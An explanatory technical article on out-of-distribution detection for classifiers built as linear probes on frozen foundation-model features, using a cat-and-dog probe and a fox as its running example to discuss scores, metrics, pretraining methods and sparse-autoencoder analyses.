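# Out-of-distribution detection for closed-set classifiers built on foundation-model features

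## What does it mean for an input to be out of distribution for a classifier?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs for which a classifier has no correct label. Most classifiers are closed-set, meaning they assign every input to one of K fixed labels. A model that sorts photographs of food into dishes will therefore also name a dish for a user's selfie, an example from the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). The usual remedy is to compute a score for each input and reject the input when its score falls below a threshold.

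Many classifiers now consist of a small trained layer on top of a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data for others to reuse. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, is a common choice. "Out of distribution" is ambiguous for these classifiers because the pretraining data cover far more kinds of object than the trained layer has labels for.

### The running example: cats, dogs and a fox

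Suppose someone wants to sort photographs into cats and dogs. They take a pretrained network as a feature extractor, which turns each photograph into a vector of several hundred numbers, its features, written z. They freeze the network, so that its weights stay as they are, and fit only a linear layer on the features of labelled cat and dog photographs. This layer is a linear probe. For each class k it has a weight vector and a bias, and from them it computes a logit, which can be any real number:

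$$f_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

The softmax function then turns the K logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the K probabilities add up to one for every input. If the user uploads a picture of a fox or an aeroplane, the probe still divides all the probability between "cat" and "dog", because the softmax has no output for "neither". A 50:50 split doesn't necessarily mean that the picture shows neither, because a blurred picture of a cat or a dog can produce the same split.

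With two classes, the probability of "cat" depends only on the difference between the two logits. Adding ten to both of them changes nothing.

### OOD is relative to the labels

The probe depends on both the cat and dog photographs and the much larger pretraining set. "Out of distribution" is defined relative to the labels of the cat and dog photographs. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the K classes and resembles the task's training data. It is OOD if it belongs to none of the K classes, whether or not the pretraining data contained its concept. The fox is therefore OOD, even though any large collection of web images includes many foxes. An OOD input whose concept is common in the pretraining data is a familiar OOD input. Conversely, "cat" is the right answer for a cat even if no pretraining image showed its breed.

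People decide what is OOD when they choose the labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that tasks are defined by humans rather than contained in the data, and that a different set of classes is a different task. If a third label, "fox", is added, the same photograph becomes ID. Anyone who builds a test set has to account for this. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for comparing detectors, takes unknown objects from the image collection TinyImageNet, but had to remove images that showed known classes. It removed 1,207 images when the known classes were the ten in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, and 2,502 when they were the hundred in the related set CIFAR-100.

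Older definitions leaned on the model and its training data. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues describes OOD inputs as coming from a distribution other than the training distribution, and gives a second wording, inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, argue that these definitions no longer fit once the classifier is CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, written out as text, and it can recognise a fox as soon as someone types the word. Their replacement is short: an OOD input is one that belongs to none of the class texts the user has provided. They wrote it for CLIP, but nothing in the reasoning depends on text. A linear probe gets its classes from labelled examples instead, and the fox is just as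 foreign to those. (Half of the older wording survives, if one takes the "want" to be the user's.)

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the next version of the benchmark, noticed that the field lacked a formal definition and wrote one. It compares two distributions over pairs of an input and its label. The second distribution is OOD with respect to the first if, for every δ between 0 and 1, some region contains more than δ of the second distribution's probability and none of the first's. In other words, a region can contain practically all of the new pairs and none of the old ones. Their example is a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier.

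Read strictly, this definition covers too much. Pencil sketches of cats would be OOD for a probe trained only on photographs, since the sketches also occupy a region of their own. Zhang and colleagues reject that consequence, and their benchmark counts an input as in-distribution if its true label is one of the K classes, however odd the input looks. Experiments on OOD detection mostly follow this label rule rather than the formula.

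### New classes and new appearances

The fox is a case of semantic shift because it belongs to a new class. The cat sketch belongs to a known class but looks different from the training photographs, which is called covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. It illustrates them with a vision system that encounters a bicycle, which is an unknown concept, and that also operates at night, when the categories are familiar but performance may drop. A pencil sketch of a fox shifts along both axes.

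The two shifts usually call for opposite behaviour. The probe should reject the fox but still label the sketched cat as a cat, so a detector that rejects everything unusual handles only the fox correctly. For most image classification, refusing a known class because of its appearance is an error. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues lists some exceptions. For example, a medical image classifier may have to be so conservative that it refuses any scan unlike those it was trained on, even if the disease is one of its classes.

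OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the known classes. Near-OOD inputs are similar to them, as the fox is to a dog, and far-OOD inputs, such as the aeroplane, are very different. Benchmarks define these groups in more than one way. In the first OpenOOD, near-OOD sets have only a semantic shift, and far-OOD sets also have an obvious covariate shift. With CIFAR-10 as the task, the photographs of CIFAR-100 are near and the handwritten digits of MNIST are far. Yang and colleagues mention the complaint that a detector may do well on the far sets by picking up superficial differences between datasets, such as a digit's plain background, without being sensitive to whether the input's class is known. OpenOOD v1.5 still groups OOD sets by content for the CIFAR tasks. For ImageNet-1K, "near" was hard to define by meaning because the thousand classes are so varied, so Zhang and colleagues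 grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder than far ones on ImageNet partly by construction.

### Neighbouring tasks

Open-set recognition is an older name for almost the same problem. It requires a classifier to label inputs from known classes accurately and to detect inputs from unknown ones. According to the 2021 survey, the two fields differ mostly in convention. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset, for instance by training on six of the ten MNIST digits and testing on all ten, and they discourage the use of extra training data. Researchers in OOD detection treat all the classes in one dataset as known and take unknown inputs from other datasets.

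Open-set research offers a useful way to describe the danger. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) uses a measure called open space risk, which is the fraction of the space given a known label that lies far from any training example. The cat-and-dog probe has high open space risk because its boundary is a flat surface through feature space, and it labels everything on one side "cat", however distant. Rejecting inputs close to the boundary doesn't change the labels in those distant regions. Bendale and Boult raise the same objection to rejecting inputs near the boundary of a linear support vector machine, another kind of classifier with a flat boundary.

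Miyai and colleagues hold that OOD detection and open-set recognition have now merged as fields. Among papers that use vision-language models at leading venues up to June 2024, they count thirteen on OOD detection and none on open-set recognition. Newer OOD tests also split ImageNet's classes into known and unknown ones, as open-set researchers used to do. But the number of papers using each term is weak evidence about whether the concepts have merged, and Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still reserve "open-set recognition" for new classes within the same domain. By their definition the fox would be an open-set problem, though the probe's user needs it rejected under either name.

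Detecting misclassified ID inputs is a different task from detecting OOD inputs. If the probe labels a badly lit cat "dog", the input is ID and has a correct label, but the probe missed it. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that one score helps with both tasks, since the top probability tends to be lower for both wrong answers and OOD inputs. But a low score doesn't distinguish a hard-to-classify cat from a fox, and the sensible next step may differ. A sharper photograph could help the probe recognize the cat, but it wouldn't give the probe a correct label for the fox.

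### Three scores

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed scoring an input by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the classifier gives its top label. Two later scores use the logits directly. All three need only a trained classifier, with no out-of-distribution examples. For each, a higher value means the input looks more like in-distribution data.

$$\text{MSP} = \max_k p_k \qquad \text{maximum logit} = \max_k f_k \qquad \text{energy} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}$$

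Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced the third in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define energy with a minus sign, so that ID inputs have low energy, and use the negative energy as the score. The formula above is this negative energy with the temperature set to one.

Suppose the probe gives a cat photograph the logits (5, 1) and an aeroplane (1, −3).

| | Cat, logits (5, 1) | Aeroplane, logits (1, −3) |
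|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Maximum logit | 5 | 1 |
| Energy | 5.02 | 1.02 |

The gap between the logits is 4 in both columns, so the MSP is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982 in both. The energy of the cat is log(e⁵ + e¹) = 5.02 and that of the aeroplane is log(e¹ + e⁻³) = 1.02. No threshold on the MSP can separate the two photographs, but any energy threshold between 1.02 and 5.02 does. Liu and colleagues explain this failure by showing that the logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy. Both the maximum logit and the energy tend to be higher for ID inputs, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that increase. They also give a real example in which a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number an MSP of 0.99, with energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

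The toy example slightly overstates the advantage of the newer scores. Cross-entropy training, the usual way to fit a probe, moves the two weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts at each step. If the weights and biases start at zero, the logits are always (a, −a), and all three scores rank inputs by the size of a. A two-class probe can produce both pairs in the table only if its two starting weight vectors do not sum to zero.

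With more classes, the scores disagree for better reasons. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that a classifier with hundreds of labels spreads its probability over classes that look alike. Suppose a dog-breed classifier is given a clear photograph of a husky and produces a logit of 9 for "husky", 9 for "malamute" and far lower values for everything else. The MSP is about 0.5, which looks like a reason to reject the photograph. The maximum logit is 9 and the energy is 9.69, and the tie lowers neither. The maximum logit is still a strong baseline. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) call it the simplest and most powerful method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, and build their own score by adding further logits to it.

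### Measuring a detector

Nearly every experiment uses two metrics. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Random scores give 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Here are ten photographs with their energies, including the cat and the aeroplane from the table above.

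| Photograph | Kind | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | ID | 6.1 |
| Cat | ID | 5.4 |
| Fox | near OOD | 5.2 |
| Cat | ID | 5.0 |
| Dog | ID | 4.2 |
| Dog | ID | 3.6 |
| Fox | near OOD | 3.1 |
| Cat | ID | 2.3 |
| Aeroplane | far OOD | 1.8 |
| Aeroplane | far OOD | 1.0 |

Six ID and four OOD photographs make 24 pairs. Two ID photographs score above the first fox, five above the second, and all six above each aeroplane, so 2 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 19 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 19/24, or 79%. For FPR95, five of the six ID photographs are only 83%, so the threshold has to drop to 2.3 to accept the last cat. That threshold also accepts both foxes, so FPR95 is 2/4, or 50%.

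On the aeroplanes alone, the AUROC is 100% and the FPR95 is 0%, but the detector is close to useless on the foxes, with an AUROC of 58% and an FPR95 of 100%. Adding more aeroplanes would improve the overall figures without improving the detector, so careful benchmarks report near and far OOD separately.

FPR95 also depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. Raising the last cat's score from 2.3 to 3.2 cuts FPR95 in half, to 25%, but moves AUROC only from 79% to 83%. On real data, one metric can even improve while the other gets worse. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier, average FPR95 over six OOD sets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, and average AUROC rose from 90.9% to 91.9%. On one of the six, a set of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8%, but AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%.

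An average can also hide large differences between kinds of out-of-distribution input. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, Hendrycks and colleagues found that using the maximum logit instead of MSP raised mean AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. The largest gain was on computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types missing from the 365, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 stayed close to 90%.

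Papers also differ in which inputs they call "positive". Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their false positives are rejected ID inputs. They count these at the threshold that rejects 95% of OOD inputs. For the ten photographs, that threshold is just above 5.2 and rejects four of the six cats and dogs, so the false-positive rate is 67% instead of 50%. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

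Neither number depends on how rare OOD inputs are in practice. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs rejects one cat or dog in twenty. If a thousand uploads include one fox, the detector wrongly rejects about fifty cats and dogs and catches at most one fox.

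## Why do pretrained features represent concepts that the task does not name?

The cat-and-dog probe can reject a fox only if the fox's features differ from those of cats and dogs. The feature extractor stays frozen while the probe is fitted, so that difference has to come from pretraining and depends on which mistakes the pretraining loss penalises. Most current feature extractors learned from a long list of labels, from captions, or from images alone.

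### Learning from many labels

The oldest method is ordinary classification with many classes. ImageNet-1K has a thousand labels, including four kinds of fox and more than a hundred breeds of dog, and the larger ImageNet-21K has about 21,000. Training fits the network and a linear layer on top of it together, using the loss −log p for each image, where p is the predicted probability of the correct label.

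Suppose the network gave a red fox and a husky identical features. The linear layer would then produce the same probabilities for both images. Since p(fox) and p(husky) add up to at most one, the average loss on the pair has a floor:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log p_{\text{fox}} + \log p_{\text{husky}}\right) \ge \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

A network that separates the two animals can bring this loss close to zero, so training favours features that keep them apart. A cat-and-dog task does not favour such features, because its training set contains no foxes and merging huskies with poodles does not raise the loss when both are labelled "dog".

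*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect among 54 ImageNet-1K classifiers. The OOD inputs came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose classes don't overlap with the thousand known ones. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a clearly higher AUROC than others of nearly the same accuracy, even with plain MSP as the score. This is a very favourable case, since those networks had already learned labels for the classes they had to reject.

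### Learning from captions

CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions. One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of N image-caption pairs. OpenAI used 32,768 at a time.
2. Turn each image into a vector with an image encoder and each caption into a vector with a text encoder. Scale all the vectors to length one.
3. Compute the dot product s between every image and every caption, which gives N² similarities.
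4. For each image, apply a softmax over all the captions in the batch and take the negative log probability of its own caption. Do the same for each caption over all the images.
5. Adjust both encoders to reduce the average of these losses.

For image i, the loss in step 4 is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where τ is a temperature that the model learns along with its weights.

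If one batch contains "a fox in the snow" and "a husky in the snow", and the two images have the same vector, their average loss again can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. Captions also mention colours, places, actions and artistic styles, so training pushes CLIP to represent these too. There is much less pressure to represent details that people rarely write down, such as the exact position of a fox's paws.

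### Learning from images alone

Meta's DINO models use neither labels nor captions. The original DINO trains two networks of the same design, called the student and the teacher.

1. Cut two large crops and several small ones from a photograph, and vary their colours and sharpness.
2. Feed the large crops to the teacher and all the crops to the student. Both networks end in a softmax over thousands of outputs, none of which has a name.
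3. Compare the teacher's probabilities t for one crop with the student's probabilities s for a different crop, using the cross-entropy −Σ t log s.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce this loss.
5. Move the teacher's weights a small step towards the student's, so that the teacher is a running average of past students.

Both networks could satisfy this loss by giving every photograph the same output. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs, which stops any one output from dominating, and by using a low temperature, which keeps the teacher's probabilities from becoming uniform. The outputs therefore have to vary between photographs but agree between crops of the same photograph. If a small crop shows only a fox's ear, the student has to match what the teacher computed from a larger part of the animal, which is easier if the student's features represent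 the kind of animal.

DINOv2 also hides some patches of the image from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's outputs for them. DINOv3 adds a loss term that keeps the similarities between patches stable over long training runs.

The argument from the log 2 lower bound doesn't apply to DINO. Its networks could give a fox and a husky the same output without increasing the loss, as long as outputs still varied enough across the whole dataset. Whether DINO features separate the two animals is therefore an empirical question.

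### A network trained only on the task

Without broad pretraining, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on three classes from CIFAR-10: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy. They then tested whether dogs could be distinguished from the known classes by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the clusters of those classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. In a plot of the features' two main directions of variation, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats.

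A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by fur, ears or four legs. Dogs have all of these, and the task does not require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. In a second example, Li and colleagues trained a much smaller network on cars and trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence as it did real trucks.

The three-class result is still weaker evidence than it looks, because a ResNet-18 has 512 features, and two classes that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may separate along other directions. Mahalanobis distance could also miss a difference that another score would detect. A more direct test is to train a classifier to tell ID from OOD images using their features.

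### The oracle test

Li and colleagues ran this test on larger networks. For each feature extractor and each OOD set, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, then measured its AUROC on held-out images. They call the classifier an oracle because it learns from OOD examples, which a real detector would not have. Its AUROC estimates how much of the difference between ID and OOD images is present in the features, whether or not a detector can find it.

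They first tried four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The OOD inputs came from ImageNet-OOD, iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and a set of textures. On the harder sets, even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate ID from OOD inputs. They then extended the comparison to twelve networks. The largest was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with about a billion parameters. On ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, its oracle still had an error (one minus the AUROC) of over 5%, which means it ranked more than one in twenty ID-OOD pairs in the wrong order.

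For each network, Li and colleagues took the best of six detection scores, including MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance, and its AUROC was lower than the oracle's at every size. Much of this gap came from directions in feature space that don't help separate in-distribution from OOD images. When they used the OOD images to choose the best 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components and kept only those, Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten percentage points on average across the four ImageNet-trained networks.

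The best components for one OOD set were poor for another. Using the top 32 components for ImageNet-OOD made one of the vision transformers considerably worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images. The features may well contain the difference between a fox and a dog, but we can't tell from cat and dog photographs alone which directions contain it.

### Is the remaining error irreducible?

Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible and state that no feature-based method can correct it. The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, because the oracle is linear. Suppose a single feature is −1 or +1 for ID inputs and 0 for OOD inputs. Any linear score puts half the ID inputs above the OOD inputs and half below, for an AUROC of 50%. The absolute value of the feature separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly. Something similar could easily happen with a thousand known classes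 and unknown ones scattered among them.

The linear oracle isn't an upper bound even on the detectors in the same comparison, because Mahalanobis distance is a nonlinear function of the features. None of the detectors beat the oracle on ImageNet-OOD, which suggests that it is a reasonable estimate, though it may still be too low. It may also be too high, because an oracle trained on one OOD set may rely on accidental differences between two collections, such as photographic style, that have nothing to do with classes. ImageNet-OOD reduces this risk because both groups of images come from ImageNet.

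The oracle also looks only at the final features, and a network may discard information on the way there. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, express this with a standard identity. Let E be the final features and R the outputs of all earlier layers, and let P and Q be their distributions for ID and shifted inputs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, splits into two parts:

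$$D(P_{R,E}\,\|\,Q_{R,E}) = D(P_E\,\|\,Q_E) + \mathbb{E}_{e\sim P_E}\, D(P_{R|E=e}\,\|\,Q_{R|E=e})$$

The last term is never negative, so adding the earlier layers can make the two distributions easier to tell apart but never harder. The identity doesn't determine how much easier, or whether a practical detector could benefit.

De la Jara and colleagues trained a small network on ID images to predict each layer's output from the previous layer's. They treated large prediction errors as a sign of an OOD input and added them to a score based on the final features. With a recent version of Mahalanobis distance as that score, FPR95 improved in 131 of 152 comparisons across 38 networks, by 4.3 percentage points on average. The gains were smallest and least reliable on the hardest near-OOD sets for ImageNet, which most closely match the case where DINOv2's oracle error remains. They compared detectors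 only with other detectors and did not measure whether an oracle given the earlier layers would get below 5%.

So the 5% is best read as the error of one linear readout from one network's final layer. It would be irreducible only if no other readout could be used.

### What a linear probe ignores

Even when the features contain the difference, a linear probe may not use it. Take a probe with 768 features, the width of a mid-sized vision transformer, and ten classes. As in the two-class case, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and nine differences determine all the others:

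$$f_k - f_{10} = (w_k - w_{10}) \cdot z + (b_k - b_{10}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 9$$

The probabilities depend on the features z only through their dot products with the nine vectors w_k − w₁₀, which span at most nine dimensions. Adding a vector v that is perpendicular to all nine therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Such vectors form a subspace of at least 768 − 9 = 759 dimensions. For the cat-and-dog probe, the probabilities depend on a single direction, and changes in the 767 dimensions perpendicular to it have no effect.

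For example, suppose a classifier uses three features, with weights (1, −0.5, 0) for "cat" and (−1, 0.5, 0) for "dog" and no biases. The third feature happens to be large for foxes.

| Photograph | Features | Logits (cat, dog) | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 3, 0) | (−1.5, 1.5) | 95% |
| Fox | (0, 3, 4) | (−1.5, 1.5) | 95% |
| Another input | (1, 5, 0) | (−1.5, 1.5) | 95% |

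The fox differs from the dog by four units along the third feature, but the probe gives them identical logits, so their MSP, maximum logit and energy are also identical. The last row shows that an ignored direction needn't be a single feature. Moving by (1, 2, 0) changes two features that the probe uses, but their effects on the logits cancel.

The maximum logit and energy can depend on one more direction than the probabilities, because they also change when all the logits rise by the same amount. With ten classes, that still leaves at least 758 directions that affect none of the three scores.

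*ViM* (2022) and *NECO* (2023), which both propose detectors, observe that the part of the features that the final layer's weights cancel out has no effect on the classification but does matter for OOD detection. *ViM* also describes earlier work that changed this part to make images that were unlike any ID image but that the classifier still labelled with high confidence. *CORE* (2026) treats even more of the features as ignored by the classifier, including everything perpendicular to the predicted class's weight vector. This is correct for the top logit alone, but the softmax compares that logit with the other nine, so some of what *CORE* treats as ignored does affect the probabilities.

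The count of unused directions depends on having far fewer classes than features. A thousand-class probe on 768 features may use every direction to some extent, but DINOv2 ViT-G/14 has 1,536 features, so its thousand-class probe leaves at least 537 directions unused. An unused direction may not contain anything useful, and finding out what it represents takes other evidence.

### Individual concepts in frozen features

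One way to look is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder computes a list h of unit activations, most of them zero, and a decoder uses them to reconstruct the features:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b) + c\right), \qquad \hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖z − ẑ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, and needs no labels. Each unit has its own direction in feature space, and researchers interpret the unit by looking at the images that activate it most.

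Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to DINOv3. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 units on the features of ImageNet patches, then checked whether single units matched the classes in ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people had outlined and named the objects. For each class, they took the best-matching unit and measured its average precision, which is 1 when the unit's activation ranks every patch of that class above all other patches.

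| Method | Mean average precision | Classes with a unit at 0.3 or better |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Principal components | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |

The autoencoder's "person" unit covered whole people, while the best k-means cluster for "person" responded to roads. A variant with nested dictionaries raised the share of matched classes to 40.5%. Beattie and colleagues also recovered parts of fish anatomy and the markings that distinguish butterfly subspecies that mimic one another, although DINOv3 had received no labels for any of these concepts.

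A failed match here is weak evidence that the concept is missing, because the features could represent it across several units. The comparison also somewhat favours the autoencoder, which had 16,384 candidates for each class, while the principal components had only 256. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that a larger dictionary artificially improves such matches, and they correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder. K-means also had 16,384 candidates and came last, but it can assign each patch to only one of them.

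Sparse autoencoders can also show which concepts a probe uses. If the features are roughly a sum of unit directions d_i, each multiplied by its activation h_i, then the logit of a class with weight vector w is roughly the sum of h_i(w · d_i) plus the bias. A unit has no effect on the probabilities if its direction is perpendicular to all the differences between the classes' weight vectors. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this relationship to study linear probes on a DINOv2 model with 768 features. Its autoencoder had 32,000 units, eight of them active for each patch, and reproduced more than 88% of the variance in the features.

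Fel and colleagues compared probes for classifying objects, outlining them and estimating depth. The probes relied on different units, often with little overlap. The classification probe used a wide range of units, the outlining probe mostly used units that respond to the borders of objects, and the depth probe mostly used units for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. For each task, the hundred most important units were concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace. Directions that matter little to one probe can therefore carry information that another uses. This is consistent with the cat-and-dog probe leaving most of the information in DINOv2's features unused.

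The concepts that features represent also vary with the pretraining method. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares several models and finds units specific to DINOv2 that respond to edges converging on a vanishing point or to the tilt of an image. It attributes these units partly to the task of predicting hidden patches. Units specific to SigLIP, which learns from captions as CLIP does, respond both to an object and to its written name. The training task plausibly contributes to these differences, but the models also differ in their training data.

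The name a researcher gives a unit can be misleading. Fel and colleagues found that some of the units most important for recognising rabbits, foxes and cats respond everywhere except on the animal, and only if the animal is in the picture. On a heat map, such a unit would seem to represent the background. Klotz and colleagues tested units more strictly by changing one attribute of an image, such as a bird's belly from plain to striped, and checking whether the matching units responded. Of all the measures they examined, only their own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that the usual measures of how interpretable units are don't correlate with one another or with a score validated in a user study. Beattie and colleagues' results are better supported because they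 compared units with labels that people had assigned.

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) examined how these units respond to OOD inputs. They trained an autoencoder on a vision transformer's features for ImageNet-1K and recorded which units each class activates most. Some plants from iNaturalist, which the classifier labelled "plant pot", activated the plant-pot units but hardly any of the units for rosehips. The activation was weaker than for real plant pots, and the same pattern held across classes. Since the autoencoder had learned only from the known classes, it could represent the plants only with units learned from those classes. Anything else the transformer represented about the plants would be in the part of the features that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

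## Why does a classifier built on such features still mislabel familiar objects?

Pretraining determines which concepts the features represent, and the person who sets up the task decides which concepts get a label. The two sets need not match, so a concept can be both represented and labeled, represented but not labeled, labeled but not represented, or neither.

| | The task has a label for it | The task has no label for it |
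|---|---|---|
| The features represent it | A cat, for the cat-and-dog probe | A fox, for the same probe |
| The features barely represent it | The position of an animal's paws, for a posture classifier on CLIP features | A dog, for the network that learned only aeroplanes, cats and trucks |

The cat is not a problem. The posture classifier's builder would notice its low accuracy on an ordinary test set. If the three-class network's features don't distinguish dogs from cats, no score computed from them can reject the dog, and the remedy is a different feature extractor.

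The fox is a familiar OOD input. Its features contain the information a detector would need to reject it, but the probe was trained only on cats and dogs and may not use the feature directions that distinguish foxes from them. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal this because it contains no foxes.

### Labels that are broader or narrower than the concepts

The four cases assume that each label corresponds to one concept, which is often false. "Dog" covers more than a hundred ImageNet classes. If the training photographs show mostly huskies and poodles, the probe should still accept a chihuahua and reject a wolf, even though the wolf's features may be closer to the husky's than the chihuahua's are.

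Li and colleagues consider 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common overall. A model of how often each breed occurs will rate a typical dog as 100 times rarer than a typical cat. A detector that rejects rare inputs would then reject dogs first, which is useless to someone looking for other species. The detector needs a representation as coarse as the distinction the user cares about, but Li and colleagues add that this representation can be hard to specify even when the user knows what counts as OOD.

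A task can also split a single pretrained concept into several classes. ImageNet-1K has a single label for airliners, so training on its labels gives a network no reason to separate two models of airliner. A probe trained to name the aircraft model may struggle with the models on its list, and rejecting one that isn't on the list will be even harder. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommend testing rejection on collections of birds, cars and aircraft, because these clearly define what counts as a new class.

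Photographs with several objects cause a different problem. A photograph of a cat beside a fox has a correct label, but it also contains something the task doesn't name, and the user has to decide whether the probe should reject it. A photograph of a cat beside a dog has two correct labels, so it should pass any OOD detector, but it is likely to have a low maximum softmax probability (MSP).

### A direct test with familiar objects

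In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran what they describe as the first study of how different pretraining methods affect OOD detection when only a light layer is fitted on top. They call familiar OOD inputs PT-OOD (pre-trained OOD).

Miyai and colleagues compared seven networks trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet-1K images. Four were ResNet-50s, one trained with labels and the others on images alone, using BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2. Like DINO, these three methods train a network to produce matching outputs for different crops of a photograph, and MoCo v2 also pushes the features of different photographs apart. The other three networks were small vision transformers, one trained with labels, one with DINO and one with iBOT, a relative of DINO that also predicts hidden patches. The researchers left out masked autoencoders,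 which learn to reconstruct missing pixels, because linear probes on their features have low accuracy even on the known classes.

Each network had frozen weights and a linear probe fitted on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101 (dishes) or Caltech-101 (objects). The familiar OOD images came mainly from ImageNet-30, a set of thirty ImageNet classes. They were test and validation images, so the networks had seen the same kinds of object in pretraining but not these photographs.

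Miyai and colleagues removed the classes that overlapped with each task. For CIFAR-100, thirteen classes remained, including acorns, toasters and strawberries. They also removed photographs likely to show people, because CIFAR-100 has labels such as "man" and "woman". One of the thirteen, "digital clock", arguably fits the CIFAR-100 label "clock", but one class is too few to explain the differences below.

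| Probe for CIFAR-100 | ID accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-10 as OOD | AUROC, ImageNet-30 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 73.77% | 73.88% | 79.98% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 76.54% | 72.87% | 72.50% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 76.33% | 73.28% | 71.67% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.91% | 69.22% | 49.23% |
| ViT-S, labels | 75.73% | 75.68% | 89.54% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 78.45% | 74.42% | 55.51% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 76.49% | 73.29% | 56.62% |

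All of these figures use MSP. On CIFAR-10 the seven probes differ by at most seven points, but on ImageNet-30 they range from chance to almost 90%. The iBOT probe has the highest accuracy in the table, but its AUROC on ImageNet-30 is 34 points below that of the transformer pretrained on labels. Miyai and colleagues also compared the probes' confidence directly on the CIFAR-10 task. The ResNet-50 probes had similar confidence on ID images, but those without label pretraining were much more confident on the ImageNet photographs.

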